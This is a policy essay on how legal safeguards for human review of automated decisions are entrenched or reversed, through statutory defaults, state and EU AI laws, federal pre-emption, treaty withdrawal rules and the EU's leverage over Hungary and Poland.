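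Colorado's new AI law gives people a right to human review of some automated decisions, but only the state's attorney general can enforce it. This limit probably reduced business opposition in 2026, but it also means few lawyers will have a financial reason to defend the right later.

### What happens when nobody acts?

Lawmakers can also protect a policy by making it the statutory default. Permanent law authorizes Social Security pension payments, so a deadlock in Congress doesn't stop them. Congress can close an office that needs new funding every year by leaving it out of the budget, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment.

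Some authorisation deadlines matter less than the deadline for funding. NTU, an American taxpayers' campaign group, complains in *reform legislation would help sunset outdated federal programs* that Congress often continues to fund programmes after their legal authorisation has expired.

The Affordable Care Act's original insurance subsidies had no end date, and opponents failed to repeal them in 2017 despite holding majorities in both houses of Congress. In 2021 Congress temporarily increased the subsidies. In December 2025, 51 senators voted to advance a bill extending the increase, but the bill needed 60 votes, and the increase expired at the end of the month. Because the increase had an end date, a minority of senators could end it by blocking the extension, without having to pass a repeal.

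Defaults matter in regulation too. Under a 1938 law, a new drug in the United States could normally go on sale after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. Since 1962 the agency has had to approve each drug first. If the agency is slow or understaffed, a new drug now stays off the market, whereas under the old rule it would have gone on sale.

Suppose a state must choose whether people or software will decide benefit claims. Both legislative chambers and the governor must agree to any new law. In each four-year term, supporters of human decisions have a one in four chance of controlling all three, and so do their opponents. The rest of the time, each side can block the other.

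| Default in the law | Who must control all three to depart from it | Chance that people decide in the first term | In the third term |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide until a new law says otherwise | Opponents, once | 75% | 56% |
| Software decides until a new law says otherwise | Supporters, once | 25% | 44% |
| Software is forbidden unless lawmakers authorise it again each term | Opponents, every term | 75% | 75% |
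| The human-decision rule lapses unless lawmakers renew it each term | Supporters, every term | 25% | 25% |

The voters and politicians are the same in every row. A permanent default gives one side an initial advantage, which fades as both sides get chances to change the law. A default that returns every term keeps its full effect, provided that nobody changes the default itself. That is a big assumption, because opponents who had full control could abolish the need for fresh authorisation instead of granting it for one term.

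Legislative deadlock keeps decisions with humans only if the legislature has to approve automating them. If a minister can approve it instead, a hostile government could authorise every system in its first week without a vote.

### How AI safeguards have fared so far

AI safeguards have taken several legal forms. The table compares five of them, starting with a company pledge that no legislature ever adopted.

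| Safeguard | Form | Who can undo it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Company policy | The company | Made in 2023, dropped in February 2026 |
| President Biden's AI order | Executive order | Any later president | Signed in October 2023, revoked in January 2025 |
| Colorado AI Act | State statute | State legislature and governor | Signed in May 2024, replaced in May 2026 before taking effect |
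| High-risk duties in the EU's AI Act | EU regulation | European Parliament and member states, on a Commission proposal | Became law in August 2024, postponed in July 2026 |
| Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation | EU regulation | European Parliament and member states, on a Commission proposal | Has applied since May 2018; changes proposed in November 2025 |

Anthropic, an American AI company, had promised to pause development of more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. The new version of its policy, effective February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It could make the change without anyone else's agreement, and a company competing with others has an obvious commercial reason to do so.

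The executive order lasted less than fifteen months, about half as long as Anthropic's promise, because the next president opposed it and could revoke it with a signature. Some of its content came back in April 2025, when Trump's budget office replaced Biden's instructions to federal agencies but still required human oversight and a way to appeal for high-impact uses of AI. A 2020 statute already required the White House to give agencies guidance on AI, which may be one reason the subject didn't disappear with the order.

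Colorado's statute needed more people to agree before it could change, but it never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it in 2024 while publicly asking legislators to revise it. Legislators couldn't agree on the revisions, postponed the law in 2025, and replaced it a few weeks before its new starting date. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, said he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time" with the first, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

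The replacement removed duties to take reasonable care against discrimination, run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026). But it kept a right to human review. A person refused a job, loan or essential government service, for instance, can ask for a trained reviewer with authority to overrule the system. Violations can cost up to $20,000 each, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026).

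In New York, legislators removed human review and kept the job protections. My guess from these two cases is that human review may have survived in Colorado because it costs a company little unless people ask for it, while the duties that Colorado dropped would have applied to every covered system from the start. Colorado's new law isn't secure yet. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was on hold after xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the earlier law. The new law should take effect on January 1, 2027.

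The EU's duties for high-risk AI include human oversight of systems used in areas such as hiring and public benefits. Most were to apply from August 2, 2026. If legislators had done nothing, the duties would have started on time, so the default favoured the safeguard. But the Parliament and the member states agreed on amendments, known as the omnibus, that took effect on July 27, six days before the duties were due to start. The omnibus moved the starting date to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, partly because the technical standards were late.

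In New York, Colorado and the EU, lawmakers weakened or postponed a safeguard after passing it but before it took effect. Companies could already estimate what compliance would cost, but nobody had used the new rights. A shorter wait between passage and taking effect would give opponents less time to act, but it would also give companies and regulators less time to prepare. If they weren't ready, the case for further delay would be stronger.

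Article 22 is the oldest safeguard in the table. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based only on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions authorised by law. Europe had a similar rule in a 1995 directive, and France had one for some decisions by 1978. A right to a human decision can therefore survive for decades as an ordinary law. But regulators and courts seldom applied the European rule in its early years, so it may have lasted partly because it inconvenienced so few people. The EU's highest court gave its first major ruling on Article 22 in December 2023, when it decided that producing a credit score could itself count as an automated decision.

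That ruling also treated Article 22 as a general ban with exceptions. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would reword the article to list when fully automated decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. Britain went further in 2025 and now allows most such decisions as long as people can contest them and ask for human intervention, though it keeps a stricter rule for sensitive data such as health records. A company in Britain can therefore usually automate first and wait for someone to complain, whereas a ban would require it to show that it fits an exception before it automates.

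### Could federal law stop states from protecting human influence?

Federal pre-emption means a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress could use it to set national safeguards for AI, but it could also forbid state safeguards and put little in their place. That would entrench weak protection, because states that wanted to require human review would first have to persuade both houses of Congress and the president to restore their power to do so, and 41 senators could block that with a filibuster.

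An older law shows how long this can last. In 1974 Congress barred states from regulating employers' benefit plans, including most of their health plans. Hawaii had just required employers to provide health insurance, and it needed an exemption from Congress for that requirement. It got one in 1983, and no other state has received one like it.

Congress can also protect state authority. Section 14(b) of the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 lets states ban contracts that require workers to pay a union. *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan 2025) counts nine Democratic platforms between 1948 and 1980 that called for repealing all or part of the act. The House voted to repeal 14(b) in 1965, but a Senate filibuster stopped the bill, even though a narrow majority of senators eventually voted to end debate. By 2023, 26 states had banned such contracts, and each of those states gave 14(b) more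 defenders.

Congress had passed no general law pre-empting state AI laws by the end of November 2026. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a broad proposal, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress, through an executive order in December 2025. The order created a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that it found too burdensome, but a bill would need support from Senate Democrats, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026).

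In July the FTC, down to two members, voted to seek comments on a statement that federal law already overrides some state AI rules, including Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no power to override state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the attempts to override state rules and the competing bills in Congress.

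The leading bill comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their June draft would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI systems, though the freeze would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026)). The later, narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate organisations that use AI, so a right to human review of a benefit decision would probably survive.

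In November, Trahan proposed turning the bill into a floor, a national minimum that states could exceed. This would bring safeguards to states that hadn't adopted any. However, someone would have to decide which state laws count as "more protective", and a company might argue in court that a state's human-review rule makes people worse off by delaying decisions.

The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats can therefore stop a bill that only Republicans support, but they can't impose a federal floor alone because they lack the votes to end a filibuster or override Trump's veto. If neither side compromises, state laws will remain in force except where a court strikes them down. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, said in May that pre-emption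 gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep passing different laws. Those differences also give AI companies a stronger reason to lobby for a single national rule.

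## How hard is it to leave a treaty?

A treaty gives other countries a reason to object when a government abandons a safeguard. Suppose a country has promised its neighbours that people will review automated decisions about welfare benefits. A later government could repeal the country's own review law with a simple majority, but it would still have to keep the promise until it left the treaty. Leaving usually requires sending a letter and waiting some months.

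### What does a treaty change at home?

In some countries judges can apply a treaty without further legislation, which lawyers call direct effect. Dutch courts must set aside a Dutch statute that conflicts with certain treaty provisions. In Britain, a treaty changes nobody's rights until Parliament passes a law to implement it. American courts apply some treaties directly and wait for Congress to implement others. A later Act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty in those courts, although the United States is still bound by its promises to the other countries.

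A government can therefore keep a treaty and drop the law that implements it. A benefit claimant might then have no case in a domestic court, even though the country was breaking the treaty. A government can also leave the treaty and keep the law. Helfer's *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict* describes withdrawals that ended an obligation in domestic law but not in international law, or the reverse.

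### The rules for leaving

Laurence Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) examines the clauses that govern withdrawal. Some treaties let a member leave at any time, while others forbid it for the first few years or allow it only at fixed intervals. The most common clause requires advance notice. Few treaties require reasons, and a typical notice is two or three paragraphs long. Arms control treaties more often require an explanation, but they usually let the departing country judge whether its reasons are good enough.

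Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, members can't leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless they intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. Governments under enough pressure have left anyway. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and several communist states left the World Health Organization (WHO) around 1950. They came back within a few years, and everyone agreed to treat their absence as a pause in participation.

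A departing country remains responsible for breaches it committed before its exit took effect, as Helfer explains in *Exiting Custom* (2010). A few treaties also keep some obligations in force for years after a member leaves. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing investments for 20 years after exit (Huikuri, 2023).

Helfer argues that countries join treaties more readily, and may promise more, if they know they can leave. But easy exit makes those promises less reliable, and members may hesitate to spend money on a treaty that their partners could soon abandon. If exit rules are too strict, however, countries may refuse to join, or may openly break the treaty when compliance becomes burdensome.

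National law determines who can give notice of withdrawal from a treaty. In 2017 Britain's Supreme Court ruled that ministers needed an Act of Parliament before starting withdrawal from the European Union, and Parliament passed one within two months. The same year, a South African court ruled that the government couldn't leave the International Criminal Court without first getting parliament's approval. The government revoked its notice, and South Africa remained a member.

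American presidents have much more freedom to leave treaties. When President Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, but the Supreme Court declined to decide the case in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). Presidents have since ended dozens of treaties alone, according to a legal blog hosted by Reason, and the Justice Department concluded in 2018 that their power to do so was no longer in serious doubt. The Constitution requires the consent of two thirds of the Senate to make a treaty, so a treaty is much harder to enter than to leave. In 2023 Congress barred the president from withdrawing from NATO without the approval of Congress or two thirds of the Senate, but nobody has tested that law in court.

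### How often do countries leave?

Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications, or about one for every 21. In most five-year periods, withdrawals came to between 0.5% and 1.3% of all ratifications made since 1945. That is roughly one to three in a thousand per year, far below the 4 to 5% yearly rate at which young American federal programmes ended or changed form. Of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945, only 191 (3.5%) had lost any members. The share was higher for older treaties, at 14% for those from the late 1940s.

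The count mixes very different events. Replacing an old labour convention with a newer one may count as a withdrawal, though it hardly weakens a country's commitments. Helfer also left out threats to leave and notices of withdrawal that governments cancelled before they took effect.

Treaties often end without any country withdrawing. Koremenos (2020), in *The Continent of International Law*, examined a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations on economics, the environment, human rights and security. The typical agreement had both a withdrawal clause and a fixed duration. More than 80% of the economic agreements had an end date, as did just over half of the environmental ones. A government that dislikes such an agreement can wait for it to expire. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

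Countries can also weaken a commitment as they make it by attaching a reservation that excludes or modifies some of its terms. Koremenos found reservations on 32% of the human rights agreements by the time they entered into force, but on 1% of the economic ones. A right to human review resembles a human rights commitment more than a trade deal, so a treaty protecting it may attract more reservations than an economic agreement would.

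Countries also rarely leave international organisations. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) found 387 withdrawals across 534 organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three or four a year, with no recent increase. Countries were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of other members, or when they were losing power relative to them. Organisations with strong enforcement didn't lose members more often. Populist and nationalist governments didn't leave systematically more often than others, although political scientists disagree about the role of nationalism.

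Some researchers interpret withdrawal mainly as a bargaining tactic. By some calculations, governments carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave, and about half of those that do leave later return. One country's departure doesn't usually lead others to leave, but it can when the country is powerful. After Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, eight countries followed within five years, although they may simply have shared its complaints.

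### Do treaties restrain governments, or attract those that need no restraint?

Low exit rates could mean that treaties hold governments to promises they would like to break, or that countries mostly join treaties whose terms they already intended to follow. If only countries without a navy signed a ban on warships, none would leave, even though the ban hadn't changed their behavior.

Political scientists have argued over whether treaty commitments change what governments do, using a promise that members of the International Monetary Fund can make not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that governments that had made the promise were much less likely to impose restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that these governments were already different when they made it, partly because the Fund encouraged countries to sign up once they were ready. After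 she allowed for this, most of the effect disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared similar countries and still found an effect. The promise may have prevented some restrictions, but simply comparing members that made it with members that didn't exaggerates its effect.

Safeguards for human influence are meant to outlast the governments that adopt them, so the most useful cases are those in which a country's interests changed after it joined a treaty. A government's decision to sign a treaty it agrees with is weak evidence of what its successor will do.

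### The landmine treaty

The 1997 landmine treaty bans its members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines. More than 160 countries joined, but Russia did not. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, several of its neighbours decided they might need mines to defend themselves. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026.

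The treaty requires a country that wants to leave to give six months' notice and a full explanation, as Helfer notes. The notice period kept the five countries legally bound for longer, but neither these conditions nor the need for domestic approval changed any government's mind. Finland's parliament voted to leave by 157 to 18.

The treaty had still made a difference. Finland destroyed about a million mines after it joined in 2012, and leaving didn't restore that stockpile. It seems unlikely that Finland would have destroyed the mines without the treaty, because it had long planned to use mines against an invasion. The treaty seems to have restrained Finland until its government came to see the danger as much greater. Norway also borders Russia but chose to stay, so the threat from Russia doesn't fully explain Finland's decision to leave.

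Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a country that is at war when its notice period ends stays bound until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty's operation, and several members objected that the treaty doesn't allow this. The wartime rule kept Ukraine formally bound, but the government looked for a way around it, which is close to what Helfer expected of exit rules that are too strict.

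Russia is a clearer case of a state evading a treaty before leaving it. It left Europe's torture-prevention convention on November 1, 2026, which ended the convention committee's mandate to monitor Russian places of detention. But Russian authorities had already refused to cooperate with the committee, according to UA.News' *Russia withdrew from the Council of Europe Convention against Torture*, so inspectors had lost access while Russia was still a member.

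### What did notice periods delay for the United States?

President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement on climate change. The agreement didn't let members withdraw in its first three years and then required a year's notice, as Huikuri explains. The exit took effect on November 4, 2020, the day after Trump lost the presidential election, and President Biden rejoined within four months. When Trump returned to office in 2025, the three-year ban had expired, so the United States had to give only a year's notice to leave again.

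| US withdrawal | Delay before it took effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement, announced 2017 | About 41 months | Left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 |
| WHO, notice given in 2020 | One year | Biden cancelled the notice before it took effect |
| Paris Agreement, notice given in 2025 | One year | Left in January 2026 |
| WHO, notice given in 2025 | One year | Left in January 2026 |

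A notice period helped when an election came before it ended, or soon after. Trump gave a year's notice late in his first term, so Biden had time to keep the United States in the WHO. In 2025 Trump acted on his first day back in office, and the year's notice ended with three years of his term left. Notice can also leave time for a deal. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas describe how Trump gave notice in 2018 that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets rules for international mail, and withdrew the notice after winning lower costs.

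A notice period doesn't make a government carry out the treaty in the meantime. When Trump announced the first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, he also said the United States would immediately stop implementing it.

In February 2025 Trump ordered a review of every intergovernmental organisation the United States belonged to, as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) note in *Exit from International Organizations*. On January 7, 2026 he announced withdrawal from 66 international bodies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that the list was less sweeping than it sounds. The United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and only a handful were on the list, such as those for tropical timber and for lead and zinc. Many of the other bodies listed were coalitions, funds and programmes. Some had no member states, including the UN University, which published their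 analysis. Trump did not withdraw the United States from the UN itself or the World Bank, where it has much more influence.

Still, the list included bodies that matter to human influence over government, such as International IDEA, which supports elections, and the Venice Commission, which advises countries on constitutions. For UN bodies, Trump defined withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law allowed. Little could delay withdrawal where no treaty required notice.

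The most important treaty on the list was the 1992 UN climate convention, which requires a year's notice to leave. The Senate approved it in 1992, but Trump decided to leave without asking the Senate again. Lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin by relying on that vote. If not, rejoining would require the votes of 67 senators.

### What would the AI convention protect?

The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that join would have to ensure that their governments' use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

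Several duties directly concern human influence. Governments would have to take measures against the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, including independent courts. They would also have to protect people's ability to join public debate and form their own opinions. If an AI system significantly affects someone's human rights, that person should get enough information to contest its decision and an effective way to complain to an authority. Each country would also have to assess AI risks, consider whether to ban some uses, and set up independent oversight.

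The convention exempts national defence altogether and doesn't require countries to apply it to activities that protect national security. Those activities must still respect international law and democratic processes, but the country carrying them out will usually be the first to judge whether they do. This leaves a large gap, because Kulveit and colleagues worry particularly about states that no longer need human soldiers or police.

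The convention fully covers private companies only when they act for a public authority. For other private uses of AI, such as a bank's lending decisions, each country can either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records that Norway promised to apply the principles to private companies, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU said it would apply the principles by implementing its own AI Act. Ten weeks after the EU's statement, the omnibus postponed the Act's human oversight duty. The EU could therefore delay a large part of what it had offered under the treaty by changing its own law.

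By late October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, in May. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member, so its ratification doesn't count toward the three.

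Signing already creates a weak obligation not to defeat the treaty's purpose. It also lets a government claim credit for supporting the treaty before accepting its full duties. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls this "expressive hard law". Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article on his analysis, suggests that governments delay ratification because it can require parliamentary votes and new laws, and because a conference of members will interpret the convention and monitor how countries carry it out once it is in force. The conference will not be a court and will be unable to impose penalties.

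Leaving the treaty will be easy. A member can give notice at any time, without giving reasons, and its withdrawal will take effect three to four months later. A newly elected government could therefore leave before its first budget. The landmine treaty had stricter withdrawal terms, and five members still left within about two months of each other.

If the convention enters into force, it will best protect people's ability to find out about and challenge a public authority's use of AI. A benefit claimant would have a stronger argument for an explanation and a complaints procedure, especially in a country whose courts apply treaties directly. But the convention gives her no explicit right to have a person decide her claim. It would do even less for people's influence over the economy because, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), it doesn't expressly regulate the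 economic and market aspects of AI. For instance, it would give no obvious support to New York's ban on replacing state employees with AI.

The Council of Europe's 2018 update to a data protection treaty comes closer to a right to a human decision. It would give people a right not to face a significant decision based only on automated processing without having their views considered. By late 2025, the update still had fewer than the 38 ratifications it needed to enter into force.

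## Do EU membership and other outside commitments keep domestic reforms in place?

The Council of Europe's AI convention would leave governments largely to police their own compliance. The European Union, by contrast, monitors its members, pays them large sums and has a court whose rulings bind them. An external anchor is an outside body or agreement that makes a domestic reform harder to undo, and EU membership is probably the strongest one available.

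If an EU country's parliament abolished the right to contest an automated decision, the EU's data protection rules would still apply, because EU law takes priority over national law and judges must set aside national laws that conflict with it. The European Commission could sue the government in the EU's highest court and could sometimes withhold EU money. To remove the right, its opponents would have to change EU law, as the omnibus did with the AI Act, or take their country out of the EU. But judges have to be willing to apply EU law against their own government, and the Commission has to decide to sue.

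### Why new democracies accept an outside court

The European Convention on Human Rights, negotiated in 1949 and 1950, was an early outside commitment of this kind. In *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes*, Moravcsik asks why any government would create a court whose only purpose was to constrain it. He recorded each government's position on whether every member should have to accept the court's authority and whether individuals should be able to bring cases against their own state.

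All six of the new democracies he counted (Austria, France, Iceland, Ireland, Italy and West Germany) wanted both to be compulsory. Six of the seven long-established democracies, including Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands, opposed at least one requirement or abstained. The exception, Belgium, changed sides only late in the talks. Greece and Turkey, which he did not count as stable democracies, were also opposed.

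Moravcsik's explanation extends Moe's argument about insurance to foreign policy. Italy's leaders had recently lived under fascism and feared a communist takeover, so they had much to gain from an outside check on later governments. British ministers saw little danger of dictatorship at home and disliked the idea of foreign judges overruling Parliament. Britain did not lead the campaign for the convention, as it should have if powerful countries had imposed it on weaker ones or old democracies had persuaded new ones to accept it. Moravcsik also found no record of threats or bribes. The governments compromised by making both requirements optional, and every member eventually accepted them.

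The categories take some judgement. France, for example, counts as a new democracy because of the wartime Vichy regime. Moravcsik is right that reclassifying France or Turkey would not remove the pattern, but a sample of fifteen governments on one continent just after a world war is small and may not tell us much about other places and times.

Supporters of the convention also hoped that the court would work as an alarm. Pierre-Henri Teitgen, its chief French advocate, asked whether fascism would have won in Italy if an international court had tried the 1924 murder of the opposition politician Giacomo Matteotti. As in Weingast's account of written rules, citizens could learn from a public ruling that the government had overstepped its limits and that it was time to resist together.

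An international ruling against a government doesn't necessarily restore what people have lost. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Hungary had violated András Baka's rights by ending his term as president of the Supreme Court early. The court awarded him money, but he did not get the post back.

Later researchers have applied the same reasoning to international organisations in general. Mansfield and Pevehouse, in *Democratization and International Organizations*, argue that countries moving toward democracy have a strong reason to join. Leaders in a new democracy can often strengthen their own position by rolling back reforms, and membership can make their promises not to do so more believable. Hafner-Burton, Mansfield and Pevehouse (2013), in *Human Rights Institutions, Sovereignty Costs and Democratization*, add that human rights institutions differ in how much they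 constrain their members. Joining one that imposes very few constraints would presumably not make those promises more believable.

These studies explain why governments join. Whether membership restrains their successors is a separate question.

### What changes once a country has joined?

The EU has the most influence over a country while that country is trying to join. Every existing member must approve a new one, so a candidate that stops reforming can be denied membership altogether. Once a country has joined, the other members have no procedure for expelling it.

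Eight post-communist countries joined the EU in 2004, and Bulgaria and Romania followed in 2007. Many observers expected their governments to start undoing reforms. In *Why No Backsliding?*, Levitz and Pop-Eleches tested this with yearly changes in democracy and governance scores for 28 post-communist countries between 1990 and 2007. Simple averages partly supported the expectation. On the World Bank's measure of corruption control, countries improved by 0.021 points a year as candidates and declined by 0.020 points a year as members.

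But scores elsewhere in the region were changing too, and the countries that joined had started with advantages. After allowing for history, religion, earlier progress and other differences, Levitz and Pop-Eleches found that new members still outperformed countries outside the EU on political rights, elections and government effectiveness, and probably on corruption. Reform had slowed but not reversed, which they called "coasting along".

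They suggest that other connections partly replaced the incentive of membership. Countries that received more EU aid improved more on government effectiveness, and those that traded more with the EU or whose citizens travelled abroad more made more progress against corruption. In a 2008 survey of 1,200 Bulgarians, people with more experience of the West were less satisfied with their government's efforts against crime and corruption. Only 8% of respondents said the EU's influence had fallen since accession, while 54% said it had grown.

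The study has two weaknesses that its authors acknowledge. The EU chose candidates that already looked promising, and when the authors adjusted for this, the effect of the EU's conditions before entry became much weaker. If those conditions achieved less than people assumed, governments had less to undo later. The data also covered at most four years of membership, all before the financial crisis.

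The later record is worse. Research described on an LSE blog (2020) found that most members in the region had suffered reversals in corruption control since the mid-2000s. Minority protection held up better because parties that represented or supported minorities, such as the Hungarian party in Romania, kept pressing for it after accession. This resembles Chilton and Versteeg's finding that rights last longer when organisations have a reason to defend them.

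Hungary and Poland had been among the most successful candidates for EU membership. Orbán began taking control of Hungary's courts and media in 2010. Poland's Law and Justice party won power in 2015, filled the Constitutional Tribunal with its own choices and later created a chamber to discipline judges. Both countries kept receiving EU money, trading with the rest of the EU and sending workers there, but these ties, which seemed to protect reform in 2007, did not stop either government.

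Membership may even have made matters worse in some ways. In *Five Questions on the State of Democracy in Europe*, Meyerrose (2024) discusses her research on how the EU's efforts to promote democracy may have had adverse effects. This may be partly because ministers negotiate EU laws in Brussels, which gives them an advantage over their own parliaments.

### What did Article 7 and the EU's court restore?

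Article 7 of the EU treaty lets the other members suspend a country's voting rights for a serious and persistent breach of the EU's basic values. Their leaders must first agree unanimously that such a breach exists. The Commission started the procedure against Poland in December 2017, and the European Parliament started it against Hungary in September 2018. Each government promised to protect the other, so neither was likely to lose its vote. Poland's case closed in May 2024, after voters had replaced the government. Hungary still had its vote when Prime Minister Viktor Orbán left office.

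The Commission can also bring an infringement case, in which it asks the EU's court to rule that a country has broken EU law. No other government has to agree. The main difficulty has been that these cases are slow.

| Who lost their posts | Time until the court acted | What they got back |
|---|---|---|
| More than 200 Hungarian judges, from January 2012 | Ten months | Compensation or a return to work, often without their former senior posts |
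| Hungary's data protection supervisor, at the end of 2011 | 27 months | Compensation |
| Polish Supreme Court judges, in July 2018 | Three and a half months | Their posts |

The Commission challenged the forced retirement of Hungarian judges under EU law against age discrimination and won in November 2012. The ruling treated the judges as unfairly treated employees and did not address why the government wanted to remove them. Hungary passed a new law with a higher retirement age in March 2013, but by then other people held many of the senior posts, and most of the judges took compensation. In the same year, according to Human Rights Watch, Fidesz removed the age limit for Constitutional Court judges so that five of its preferred judges could stay.

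The data protection case is closer to a safeguard for human influence, because the supervisor, András Jóri, checked how the state used people's data. Hungary replaced his office almost three years before his term was due to end in September 2014. In April 2014, the court held in *Commission v Hungary* (C-288/12) that a government can't end a supervisor's term early just by reorganising the office. Otherwise, every supervisor would have a reason to avoid annoying the government. This principle is useful for designing an AI regulator in Europe, but Jóri's original term had only five months left by then, and he never returned to office.

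Poland's judges did better because the EU Court of Justice acted before deciding the case. After the Polish government lowered the Supreme Court's retirement age from 70 to 65, the EU court ordered Poland in October 2018 to let the affected judges return to work while the case continued. Poland changed its law within weeks. By the final ruling in June 2019, the EU court was also treating judicial independence as a requirement of EU law in its own right, so the Commission no longer had to present an attack on the courts as age discrimination.

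Poland resisted longer over its disciplinary chamber. From autumn 2021 the court fined it €1 million a day, later reduced to €500,000, for failing to suspend the chamber's work. Poland replaced the chamber in July 2022, but the court wasn't satisfied, and the fines passed €500 million. The Commission deducted them from Poland's EU funds.

### Holding back money

In 2022 the EU began withholding money from Hungary on a much larger scale. Xinhua's *EU Commission proposes unlocking 4.2 billion euros in frozen funds for Hungary* (2026) says the EU froze 55% of the commitments in three regional development programmes because of problems with public contracts, conflicts of interest and weak prosecution of corruption. The EU also blocked Hungary's share of its pandemic recovery fund until the country met a list of conditions.

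Orbán's government strengthened the judges' self-governing council in 2023, and that December the Commission released about €10 billion. It did so the day before a summit at which the other leaders needed Orbán not to block membership talks with Ukraine. The Commission denied any connection, but the European Parliament thought Hungary's reforms inadequate and sued the Commission. Whatever the Commission's reasons, the timing shows a weakness of withholding funds. A government that can veto other EU decisions can offer to drop its veto in exchange for the money.

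Most of the remaining money stayed frozen until Orbán lost the election of April 12, 2026. Péter Magyar had campaigned on getting it back. On May 29 he and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a deal worth €16.4 billion. Fakti.bg's *Historic day for Hungary* reports that the EU had frozen about €18 billion. Hungary applied the same day to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud involving EU money, according to the Los Angeles Times' *European Union unlocks billions in funding for Hungary after rapid reforms* (2026). Orbán had long refused to join. Magyar said "just a few weeks were enough" to reach an agreement (Pala 2026, *EU unlocks billions in funds for Hungary after reform progress*).

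| Money in the May deal | Position by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| €10 billion from the recovery fund | The Commission found 126 of 127 conditions met; final assessment still to come |
| €4.2 billion in regional funds | Released in October |
| About €2 billion more in regional funds | Still frozen in September; Hungary promised the remaining reforms by the end of the year |

Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026) reports that the October decision also restored access to the Erasmus+ student exchange and the Horizon Europe research programme. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color's *Bruselas entrega 10.000 millones a Hungría en único pago* (2026) reports that the exchange ban had covered 21 universities. Orbán's government had placed many universities under trusts run by its allies.

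Hungary asked for its recovery money on September 30, the last possible day. It had fully met every condition except one, a report on how well its tax rules worked. The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark* explains that Hungary has two months to respond, after which the Commission may reduce the payment. Officials expected the penalty to be "minimal", according to Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026).

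The delay still cost Hungary money. Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană deblochează 4,2 miliarde de euro pentru Ungaria* puts the regional funds suspended in 2022 at €6.3 billion, which is €2.1 billion more than the EU released. Suspended money expires if a country doesn't recover it within two years of its budget year. Hungary lost about €1 billion this way at the end of 2024, and a similar loss a year later would account for the rest of the difference. Students and researchers also lost opportunities that the October decision couldn't restore.

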